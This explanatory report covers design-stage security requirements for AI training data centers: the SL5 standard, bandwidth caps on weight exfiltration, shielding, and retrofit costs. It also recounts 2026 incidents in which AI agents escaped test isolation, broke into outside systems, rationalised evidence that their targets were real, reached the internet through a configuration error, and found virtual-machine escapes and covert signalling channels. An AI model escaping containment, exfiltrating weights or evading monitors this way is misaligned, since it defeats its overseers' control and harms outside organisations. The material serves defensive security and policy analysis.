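# Design-stage safety requirements for AI training facilities and whether they are complied with

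## What a design-stage safety requirement is

A design-stage safety requirement is a legal, contractual or voluntary rule that a facility's builders must plan safety measures and build them in before it operates. Governments have applied such rules to construction sites, chemical plants, offshore platforms and nuclear power stations for decades. Proposals to extend them to the data centers that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, are much newer. Supporters argue that a measure costs less to include in the design than to add to a running facility. They also expect companies that have paid for a measure to keep using it, but this is harder to establish because it concerns what people do years after construction ends.

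### AI training facilities and their safety measures

An AI training facility is a data center that a company builds or uses to train frontier models, together with its chips, network, building and power supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from a research group that tracks the industry, describes such a facility as a group of buildings full of computers in tall cabinets called racks. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and large machines outside release the heat. Power comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site or from both, usually with diesel generators as backup. Building and equipping OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, takes about $32 billion,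 around two years and a few thousand workers.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in operation in November 2026, with an estimated 1,037 megawatts for its computers. A whole site may not be devoted to a single training run, because companies run many jobs at once and divide sites among users. A rule for "training facilities" therefore has to specify whether it covers a site where one hall is used to train models and the next to serve customers.

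Some safety measures depend on construction more than others, and walls, doors and shielding depend on it most. For example, computers give off electromagnetic signals from which a spy can sometimes recover secrets. The defense is to put metal shielding around the room or rack and condition the power lines. Adding these protections to a hall where racks are already running would probably mean emptying the hall.

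The next requirement is network separation, which protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. They are safer on a network with no outside connection and a physical cap on how fast data can leave. The cap may be a small device, but it protects little if the designers left other routes for data to leave the hall. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the highest of the RAND Corporation's five security levels, lists facility construction and hardware procurement among the things that nobody can fix at short notice.

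Manufacturers need years to develop chip protections such as memory that the host computer cannot read, and nobody can add them to a finished chip. But these protections depend little on the building. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the working life of chips and servers at three to six years, so a site that opens without protected chips can get them at the next replacement. The protections therefore need to be specified before the chips are ordered, which can be after the site is built.

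One way to stop work is a software command that ends a job, which engineers can write at any time. Another is a switch that cuts the power to one hall, which needs separate circuits. Monitoring equipment (cameras, power meters, devices that record network traffic) mainly needs space, electricity and cable routes. Crews can add it later, though bad placement is expensive. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a paper for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, gives examples such as cameras meant to recognize faces but mounted 18 feet up, and misplaced cabling and control equipment that requires costly rework. Access rights, limits on which code may run and automated checks on a model's behavior are all software. A company can quickly improve them or switch them off, so a rule about construction has little effect on them.

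### The forms a requirement can take

The same measure can enter a project by several legal routes. The table gives invented examples, all concerning a switch that cuts the power to one computer hall.

| Form | What the rule demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | A particular piece of equipment or construction | A manual switch of a stated type at the door of each hall |
| Safety goal with a safety case | A result, and a structured argument with evidence that the facility is safe enough for a stated use | Proof that staff can stop all computing in the hall within 60 seconds |
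| Hold point | Agreement from a regulator or inspector before the project passes a stage | No chips enter the hall until an inspector has watched a test |
| Contract term | A promise to a customer, landlord or lender | The tenant pays no rent until the switch works |
| Costed requirement | A price for the safety measures in the budget or contract | $2 million for switches, which the contractor may not spend on anything else |
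| Disclosure | A public statement or a report to an authority | The company states which halls have a switch |
| Readiness requirement | Provision for adding the measure later | Space and cabling for a switch, but no switch |

Scholars of regulation use a coarser classification. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) describes the scheme of a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government. The scheme sorts rules by whether they prescribe means or ends, and by whether they address one link in the chain that leads to an accident (micro) or the accident risk as a whole (macro). The fixed specification in the table is a micro-means rule, the 60-second goal is a micro-ends rule, and an order to set up a management system for finding and reducing risks is a macro-means rule. The common label "performance-based" blurs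 these categories because, as the National Academies point out, people use it both for rules that set an outcome and for rules that require a management system.

Inspectors can check a fixed specification quickly, but it can become outdated. Nvidia now plans to release new chips every year and a large site takes about two years to build, so a detailed specification written at the approval stage may describe equipment that is no longer sold when the site opens. A safety case can adapt to changes in technology, provided that its reviewer knows enough to find the flaws in it.

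Hold points are part of what the National Academies call preapproval, the strategy behind permits and licenses. A hold point needs a clearly defined date, but Dunton describes data center campuses where one hall goes live while the next is still being built, so "before it operates" means a different date for each hall. The argument for a costed requirement also draws on Dunton's paper, which says that physical security often gets 5 percent or less of the build budget, that managers cut it late in the project, and that the missing items are retrofitted later. The association's members sell security equipment, so the complaint should be treated with some caution.

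### Inherently safer design and the price of late changes

In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) connects the lecture with the rise of what engineers now call inherently safer design. Engineers usually designed a plant, then looked for its hazards and added equipment to control them. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz proposed avoiding the hazard instead, by using less of the dangerous material, replacing it with a safer one, using it in a milder form, or doing without the dangerous step.

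Kletz's example of fire protection shows how design choices affect later operation. A water spray is active protection because someone or something has to turn it on. Insulation is passive because it needs no such action, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Building with a material that cannot burn removes the need for either. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps model weights at one site has fewer copies to guard than one that keeps them at five.

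Some of this is still possible after a facility opens. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* covers such changes, and after the toxic leak at Bhopal in 1984 many companies drastically cut their stocks of dangerous intermediates. But people generally believe that opportunities shrink and costs grow as a project advances, though the evidence for this is uneven.

Szymberski's time-safety influence curve, drawn in 1997, shows the ability to influence safety on a construction project falling steeply before building starts. The curve rested mostly on anecdote until researchers began to test it. *The relationship between pre-construction decision-making and the effectiveness of risk control* (Lingard, Saunders and colleagues) draws on 288 interviews about 43 pieces of work on 23 projects in the United States and Australasia. It scores each safety measure from 1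 for protective clothing to 5 for removing the hazard. The larger the share of measures a project chose before construction, the better its average score, with a correlation of 0.737. That correlation is strong, but the Australian cases averaged 3.69 and the American ones 2.48, so national practice may account for part of it. The scores also rate the type of measure rather than counting injuries. *Validation of Time-Safety Influence Curve Using Empirical Safety and Injury Data* (Karakhan, Rajendran and Gambatese, 2018) reports that incident rates on 64 US projects varied with the timing of safety input. Firms that think about safety early may also be careful in other ways, which could explain some of that variation.

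Neither study measured cost. For that, people often cite *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), a NASA study of systems like large spacecraft and military aircraft. It estimates that a mistake in the requirements that costs 1 unit to correct immediately would cost 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during testing, and between 29 and more than 1,500 in operation. One of the three methods behind these figures used a hypothetical project, and the range for operation is so wide that it is of little use in a budget.

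The belief has much less support in software. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects and found no consistent rise in the effort to fix a mistake as it aged. It also traced nearly every citation for the belief to one 1981 textbook and related works, whose underlying data nobody can now inspect. The projects were small, with a median length of 61 days, and the published comparisons end at acceptance testing, before the software is in service. Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) fitted a curve to 7,000 defects in another dataset, in which fixing time grows with the square root of the delay, so a mistake four phases old takes about twice as long to fix as a mistake one phase old.

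None of these studies compared the cost of adding the same measure to a data center before and after it opened. IAPS, a think tank, drew on 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which says that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset and sometimes only possible then. This informed opinion is convincing for shielding and circuits, where a late change means demolition, but not for anything that engineers can deliver as an update.

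### Build in now or retrofit later

An operator's decision comes down to a short inequality. Let c be the cost of building a measure in at the design stage, p the chance that the operator will need it later, r the cost of the retrofit, and L the loss from downtime during the work. Leaving the measure out has an expected cost of p(r + L). An operator who considers only its own money, and ignores interest, should build the measure in now if

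c < p(r + L)

In an invented case, c is $60 million and r is $150 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt US site more than $500 million over its life (roughly $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its value). A quarter of $500 million gives an L of $125 million for a three-month delay. r + L is then $275 million, so building in saves money on average if p exceeds 60/275, or about 22 percent.

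L is the least certain number here. The Carnegie model gives about $178 million for a three-month delay, rather than a quarter of the annual figure, because it discounts cash flows in whole years. With that value the threshold is 18 percent. A bigger problem is that the estimate is for opening late, whereas a retrofit would mean shutting down a site that is already running. Opening late mostly postpones income, and the operator often has not yet received the chips, which arrive near the end of construction. A shutdown would leave billions of dollars of chips idle. The study estimates revenue at nearly $200 million a month when such a site first reaches full capacity, so closing all of it for three months could lose the operator close to $600 million, which would lower the threshold to about 8 percent. Retrofitting one hall at a time would cost much less.

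Carnegie's estimate fits better on the other side of the inequality. If the measure itself delays the opening by three months, c rises from $60 million to $185 million and the threshold rises to 67 percent. Kletz found the same reluctance to risk delay in the chemical industry. Project managers avoided a compact rotating device that was safer and could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment, because the saving was small relative to the whole project and an unfamiliar machine might delay full output.

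A readiness requirement reduces r and L. Suppose that spending $10 million on spare space and cable routes would cut the later bill from $275 million to $175 million. That spending pays off once p exceeds 10 percent, a much lower threshold than for the full measure.

The calculations so far leave out harm to outsiders. A thief who copies model weights may harm people who never dealt with the company, and IAPS argues that firms underinvest in security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach to society. Call H the harm to outsiders that occurs because the measure is missing when the need arises. Society's test is then c < p(r + L + H). At a p of 10 percent, the operator in the example would spend $60 million to save an expected $27.5 million, so it declines. Society would want the measure if H exceeded $325 million. That threshold doubles to $650 million if the measure would prevent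 only half of the harm, and IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. The case for a mandate is that some measures pass society's test but fail the operator's. It applies to particular measures with a large H and a high retrofit cost, and it is weaker where liability or insurance already makes the operator pay for harm to others.

The law also affects the chance that a facility will have to be retrofitted. Grandfathering exempts existing facilities from a rule that new ones must meet. An operator who expects it can ignore the risk of a compulsory retrofit and has a reason to start construction before the rule takes effect. Existing nuclear plants in the United States have partial protection of this kind under the backfit rule, which requires the regulator to justify most new demands on them.

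### Measuring whether a rule works

Suppose a law requires the power switch in every hall. Paper compliance means the company has the required documents and approvals, regardless of what it built. An as-built check compares the finished hall with the approved design to see whether the switch is there and on the right circuit. Operating compliance means the company keeps the switch working and in use for the life of the site, which includes testing it and not bypassing it after a false alarm. Safety outcomes are the accidents, thefts and other harms that occur or are avoided.

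A design that meets safety requirements on paper is weak evidence that the facility was built to that design or still operates as intended. Dunton reports that some data center operators discover only after the warranty has expired that parts of their security systems are missing or wrongly installed. Owners may issue specifications of more than 70 pages, with exact part numbers, and still not see what the subcontractors order. Dunton recommends accepting a system only after witnesses have seen it work, which helps ensure that it matches the design but doesn't show how it will perform five years later.

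Outcomes matter most but are the hardest to interpret. Lingard and colleagues avoided accident counts because even a stable safety system produces a varying number of accidents, and a site without any may just have been lucky. The problem is worse for catastrophes. The National Academies suggest tracking near misses and other precursors, but warn that these may not correlate well with major accidents. The number of AI data centers available to study will also be small for some time; Epoch AI covers 99. If one site in a hundred suffered a serious breach each year (an invented rate), a rule that halved the risk at 50 new sites would prevent an average of one breach every four years, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

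Comparing new facilities with old ones does not solve this. New sites have newer equipment and perhaps better staff, so they would probably be safer even without the rule. Grandfathering distorts the comparison further, since owners may rush projects through before the deadline and keep exempt sites running longer than they otherwise would.

Comparing the years before a rule with the years after has different problems. Legislators often act after a disaster, when the accident rate is unusually high and likely to fall anyway, and companies respond to the disaster as well as to the law. If the law also requires reporting, recorded incidents can rise even as actual incidents fall. Reviews that search past accidents for design causes can also be biased. Lingard and colleagues cite one that linked 42 percent of 224 American construction deaths to design, but they warn that researchers who look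 for such links tend to find them. Stronger evidence comes from comparing similar projects just before and just after a deadline, or similar places with and without the rule, when inspectors have also gone back to check whether the equipment still works.

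## Security standards for new AI training facilities

No security standard for AI training facilities has existed long enough for inspectors to gather evidence of that kind. The main drafts date from 2026, and companies follow them voluntarily, if at all. The SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026, is the draft most concerned with construction. It covers only requirements with long lead times, so it is a good guide to what a design-stage requirement for AI might contain.

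The document was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit with about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from AI companies and data center operators. The listed contributors include OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic, though being listed does not imply endorsement. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to.

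### The attacker behind Security Level 5

RAND introduced the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker than the one before. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company at SL2 can hold off professional but opportunistic hackers, but not cybercrime syndicates or its own staff. SL3 adds protection against those two. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades.

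The requirements are written mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it can afford to cut the model off from the outside world. Several of the requirements make sense only if the company is in this position.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. A spy agency that stole weights would have no reason to announce it, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Without such cases, the argument for SL5 rests on what states can do and what they would gain, not on known thefts.

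### A closed network with enclaves for the weights

Under the standard, the network used to develop, train and internally run the protected models has no connection to any outside network. It may span several sites, but each link between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains smaller areas called Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to the weights, including training systems. Only code that engineers have tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Any research experiments an AI model runs take place outside the enclave on confined machines.

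Each enclave has to be in a single facility. Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly over a network, and staff must use encrypted drives to carry any transfer above the outbound limit. A training run that handles protected weights therefore needs a single site with enough power for the whole run. The industry is partly moving toward training across sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how Microsoft joins distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rule. They speculate that sites could train together by exchanging updates once a day on physical drives.

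### The bandwidth cap in numbers

The outbound limit is the simplest of the protections to analyze. If the weights take up W bytes and the cap is b bits per second, copying them out takes at least

t = 8W / b

seconds. IAPS describes frontier weights as terabyte-scale, so take a model of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The right-hand column shows how much ordinary text could leave through the same connection, at about four bytes per token (a token is a word or part of a word).

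| Cap on outbound data | Time to copy 2 TB | Text output that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 310 million tokens per second |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 3.1 million tokens per second |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kbit/s | 5 years | 3,100 tokens per second |

At 1 Mbit/s, a thief using the whole connection has to go unnoticed for 185 days. If the thief hides in normal traffic by using only a tenth of the capacity, the theft takes five years. But a thief who can run code inside the enclave might shrink the model first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the 185 days to 46, though it would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

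The standard does not set a figure for the cap. Thiergart and colleagues tell each organization to choose a limit based on the size of its model and its own view of the threat, and they list the specific thresholds among their open questions. A company could choose 100 Mbit/s, at which the example model could be stolen in less than two days, and argue that its monitoring would detect the theft sooner.

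The cap also depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave, which is true for research. At 1 Mbit/s, 31,000 tokens per second could serve about 600 people at once, assuming each receives 50 per second. That is enough for a research staff but far too little for a product with millions of users. A company that sells access to the same model has to keep copies behind much faster connections, and the cap at the training site does not protect those copies.

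Limiting a facility's outbound bandwidth does not protect ideas. IAPS points out that people can memorize or pass on an algorithm but not a terabyte of weights. A 10-kilobyte note on a new training method would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in less than a tenth of a second. RAND has written a separate framework for algorithmic insights, with its own five levels and 44 ways an attacker might obtain them.

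### Shielded rooms, chips and staff

Thiergart and colleagues draw their room requirements from ICD 705, the directive for facilities where US intelligence agencies handle their most closely held information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Ducts, pipes and cables must leave no gaps where they enter, which is presumably harder to achieve in a hall full of liquid-cooled racks than in an office. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the sensitive material.

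Designers also have to build in shielding against stray electromagnetic signals as far as practicable. Racks that process protected models get a second layer, which weakens signals by 100 decibels (a factor of 10 billion in power) across most of the radio range. Ordinary data centers have little reason to include this shielding. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from a US think tank, found that widely used standards rarely recommend adequate controls on stray signals outside classified sites.

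The chip requirements address attackers who already control the host computer or have physical access to the hardware. The AI chip must hold its own keys, block the host's access to its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, resist tampering and run only signed code. Current products do some of this. Thiergart and colleagues object that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area in the separate main processor, and that manufacturers' threat models leave out physical attacks. Nvidia's description of its verification service is consistent with the first point, since the service checks a report from the AI chip together with measurements from the main processor.

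Buyers need to raise these requirements while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. But a data center developer can do little if the manufacturer refuses, and FAI notes that having few suppliers weakens buyers' bargaining power. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will be available in time. To partly get around the manufacturers, they suggest running only bundles of operations that have been verified as unable to leak data.

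Staff vetting uses five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the US government's background questionnaire, and the company also interviews staff in the top two levels and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the shielded rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must always be present. Visiting repair technicians need an escort throughout.

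The standard's first open question is whether private vetting can ever be good enough. A company can't search government intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues think it may need classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also doubt whether companies can do the necessary staff monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

The standard does not sort its requirements by project stage, but their content implies an order.

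| Measure | Earliest stage at which it must be settled | What is left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Closed network | Site choice, if several sites will share it; otherwise building design | Keeping outside connections out |
| Weight Enclaves | Site choice, because each must fit in one facility | Approving and signing code |
| Bandwidth cap | Building design, which determines the routes out | Buying the device, setting the limit, watching traffic |
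| Shielded rooms | Site choice for the outer fences and buffer areas; building design for the rooms | Guarding doors and answering alarms |
| Chip protections | Procurement, years before delivery | Testing samples and checking firmware |
| Staff vetting | Operation, though the choice of site determines which privacy law applies | Repeated checks and monitoring |

The closed network, the enclaves and the cap need the right layout, but they work only if the operator maintains them every day. An operator could raise the cap or connect an outside cable in an afternoon.

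### What the other standards cover

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, came out on July 27, 2026, and NIST took comments until September 25. It covers the computing environment, meaning how people and programs get access, how administrators manage the machines, and where computation and storage happen. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel, all of which NIST assigns to a related initiative.

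The draft recommends security by design. Guo and Tomlinson say this lowers the cost of fixing problems and reduces the risk of breaches, but they cite no data for either benefit. They also say, without giving a figure, that some high-security sites can limit the rate of data passing through their gateways. Most of the measures they discuss, such as logging, access control and firmware checks, can be improved after a site opens. NIST has therefore started with the part of the facility that is easiest to change later, while developers are already building the rest.

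A European specification has much the same scope. *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes rules for computing platforms from the standards body ETSI. The rules include a ban on remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts, separation between customers who share a chip, and a way to resume training after a cyberattack.

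The missing federal work may be under way. CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, presented an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" at a NIST workshop in July 2026 but does not appear to have published the text. At the same workshop, a member of the SL5 Task Force presented "AI705", which adapts the rules for intelligence facilities to AI data centers. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

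Two other RAND documents matter for the timing of security work. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against 31 of the most feasible kinds of attack. RAND designed the controls for step-by-step adoption within six to 12 months. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design that aims directly for SL5, but for facilities that run finished models and do not train them. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It also relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified.

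RAND believes that companies or governments could build these inference sites today with proven technology. The sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which RAND accepts would rule out many uses. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND's conclusion about feasibility does not apply to training sites, because their software changes constantly.

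### Is it really too late after construction?

Thiergart and colleagues claim that nobody can retrofit these measures at short notice, which the task force takes to mean about six months. This is plausible, since shielding a hall full of running racks would probably take longer than that. Building a new hall would probably take longer too, but a company that decides in 2027 that it needs SL5 could put the measures into its next site instead of its existing one. If construction took around two years, as at Abilene, that site would open in 2029. Whether that is too late depends on how fast AI research becomes automated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own page, states that companies on their present path will probably not reach SL5 before then.

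The six-month target appears to require that a facility be ready to move to SL5, rather than fully meet it from the start. The developer would build the shielded rooms and order the protected chips early, then close the network and tighten the limits when a model became dangerous enough to justify it. This seems more reasonable than requiring every new training site to operate at SL5 from the first day, especially as some may never hold such a model.

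There is much less support for the claim that designing security in early saves money. Neither IAPS nor Guo and Tomlinson publish a comparison, and Thiergart and colleagues give no cost estimate. The only public figure appears to be Nevo's estimate that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. Nevo does not break this down, and the Abilene site costs about $32 billion without SL5, so the estimate gives almost no indication of how much security adds to the cost. Nevo also proposes that government agencies assess existing facilities for their retrofit potential, so the cost of retrofitting is unknown too. Without both costs, nobody can work out whether building security in now is cheaper for a given site.

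Below SL5, the evidence gives retrofitting some support. If RAND is right that a company can put SL3 controls in place within a year, a rule meant to protect against criminals and disloyal employees has little need for design-stage requirements. It could set a deadline for every site, old or new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that companies could make some improvements relatively quickly with a coordinated effort.

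*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with extreme risks from AI, takes a contrary view even on the hardest attacks. It argues that retrofits become much cheaper if the defender tolerates a small leak. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. This applies the arithmetic of the bandwidth cap to hidden channels such as electromagnetic signals.

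The argument works for weights but not for small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would leak through the same channel in about a twentieth of a second. A spy who had already stolen one of the encrypted drives that staff carry between enclaves might need only that key to read it. A company that keeps its keys in well-protected hardware might therefore manage with modest shielding, while one that doesn't would need expensive shielding. So the decision on shielding depends partly on the chips, which the developer may not have chosen when the architect designs the walls.

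A more practical objection to a mandate is that the standard is not ready to build from. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how much shielding the racks require, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several shielded areas share. An architect needs those answers before starting. Nevo recommends building small prototypes first, for running models rather than training them from scratch, and then building at full scale. If a government made SL5 compulsory for training sites now, it would skip the prototypes meant to reveal design mistakes, and developers might later have to retrofit the security measures.

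### Threats from the model itself

Thiergart and colleagues recognize that a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility. They treat it as a kind of insider and argue that defenses against states largely cover it. The bandwidth cap, for example, works the same way whoever is sending the data. They justify the shielded racks partly by the possibility that an advanced model could signal through its own electromagnetic emissions. But version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned AI; they leave those to later revisions.

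The overlap is incomplete because a spy has to get in, whereas the model is already inside the enclave and may write much of the code that engineers are asked to approve. The standard also lets AI-run experiments use code that humans have not fully reviewed, as long as it stays on confined machines outside the enclaves. Confining those machines is therefore very important, and it depends mostly on software.

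Data from outside is another weak point because it could contain text designed to corrupt or hijack a model. The standard requires companies to hold such data in a separate area and screen it. According to the standard, even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and nobody knows whether research will solve the problem.

US agencies have since addressed threats from the model itself, but not through construction requirements. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, which NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on October 16, 2026. The agencies advise companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to build ways to block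 or terminate their activity quickly. A company could adopt most of these practices at a site that is already running.

### Who would check

At a government facility built to ICD 705, a government official decides whether the rooms pass. The SL5 Standard gives that role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and doubt whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The company also chooses its own bandwidth limit and how often to test whether data can get out. It could formally meet the standard with a high limit and a test every few years, and no outsider would have a right to know.

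NIST's draft is voluntary for private data centers, and NIST does not inspect them. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains how such documents can become binding. Federal procurement rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, the general catalog of security controls on which both the SL5 Standard and RAND's SL3 controls build. The government could also require contractors to follow an AI data center standard, or write the standard into a lease of federal land. However, procurement rules would cover only the systems that companies supply to the government, and the SL5 Task Force is most concerned about a facility where a company keeps its best model for its own use.

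Customers, insurers and investors could also demand proof of a company's security. IAPS expects a standard to help companies provide it, but an insurer would need staff who know what to look for and access to the site. Under Nevo's more demanding proposal, government teams would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using break-ins, deception and previously unknown software flaws, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Repeated attacks would show whether the operator had kept the protections working, which a certificate issued at opening could not.

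## Changes made to running AI facilities after the 2026 containment failures

The closest thing to a test of retrofitting at AI facilities came in 2026, when companies had to secure systems that were already running. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any human telling them to. According to California's later complaint, as summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

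OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected.

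### A flawed design or a faulty setup

OpenAI's July failure came from a weakness in the design of the isolation that nobody knew about, so an inspector who compared the environment with its plans would have passed it. Anthropic's design was sound, but the partner's environment did not match it. Anthropic said in an assessment published in September that it believed the incidents would not have occurred with the intended isolation in place. An as-built check would probably have found the open connection. Without one, the problem went unnoticed for months. A further search in August found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

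Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for partners, who should verify the isolation before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. A single inspection at handover is not enough, because engineers set up test environments repeatedly and one wrong setting can undo the design each time. The company admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration itself. A design-stage rule for training facilities would probably not have covered this failure, because the environments belonged to a contractor.

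Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model misbehavior. It changed its mind in September, after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated repeat of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict real-world behavior, but the rates are high enough that a company can't rely on a model to behave well if isolation fails.

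### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI needed more than one attempt to improve containment. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the first, which the company announced in August. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It tightened network restrictions, isolated untrusted code more strongly and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Many jobs stayed on hold until engineers moved them to upgraded environments. OpenAI also replaced the live web with a stored copy that models could browse during training, but kept some outside connections for logging, performance data and checking users' identities.

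On September 20, a model in training found a configuration error and got limited access to the internet, where it contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that this was impossible. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. Much as at Anthropic, the safety case described the network as closed when it was open.

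OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It had teams of its own AI agents attack the containment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every outside service the company had kept. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The agents did find ways out of virtual machines, the software compartments that separate programs on a shared computer, and a way to signal to one another through shared hardware.

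OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on November 18, 2026, describes the resulting system. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. These reviews are hold points, but OpenAI sets the conditions and decides whether it has met them.

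| Change | Layer | What earlier design could have improved |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copy of the web | Software | Little, since engineers can build one at any time |
| Wider monitoring of models | Software | Enough spare chips and power to run it |
| Central system for stopping jobs | Software | A separate power switch for each hall, as a backup |
| Stronger isolation between programs | Software | Separate machines for agents that must not communicate |
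| Cluster cut off from the internet | Network | Logging and identity checks that need no outside connection |
| Safety cases and stage reviews | Procedure | Nothing in the building |
| No announced change | Building | Unknown |

Early design would probably have saved more work on the network than anywhere else. If OpenAI had built the cluster with its own internal logging and identity checks, it would have had fewer outside connections to find and close, and perhaps fewer jobs to move.

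Monitoring software uses some of a facility's computing capacity. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20 percent to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. If a site monitors all its work and runs the monitors on its own chips, about 83 percent of its capacity is left for the work itself. A developer who knows this in advance can order more chips and power, but the operator of a site already at full capacity has to cut back on other work.

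A stricter separation would have affected the choice of site. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports an argument by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that physically disconnecting data centers would mean stationing research teams at them. Adler doubts that the extra security would be worth it. His objection is strongest for a remote site that a company chose for its power supply. It would be weaker if the company had planned from the start for offices there, or for secure links of the kind the SL5 Standard allows between sites. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether its researchers can still reach the training cluster from their usual offices.

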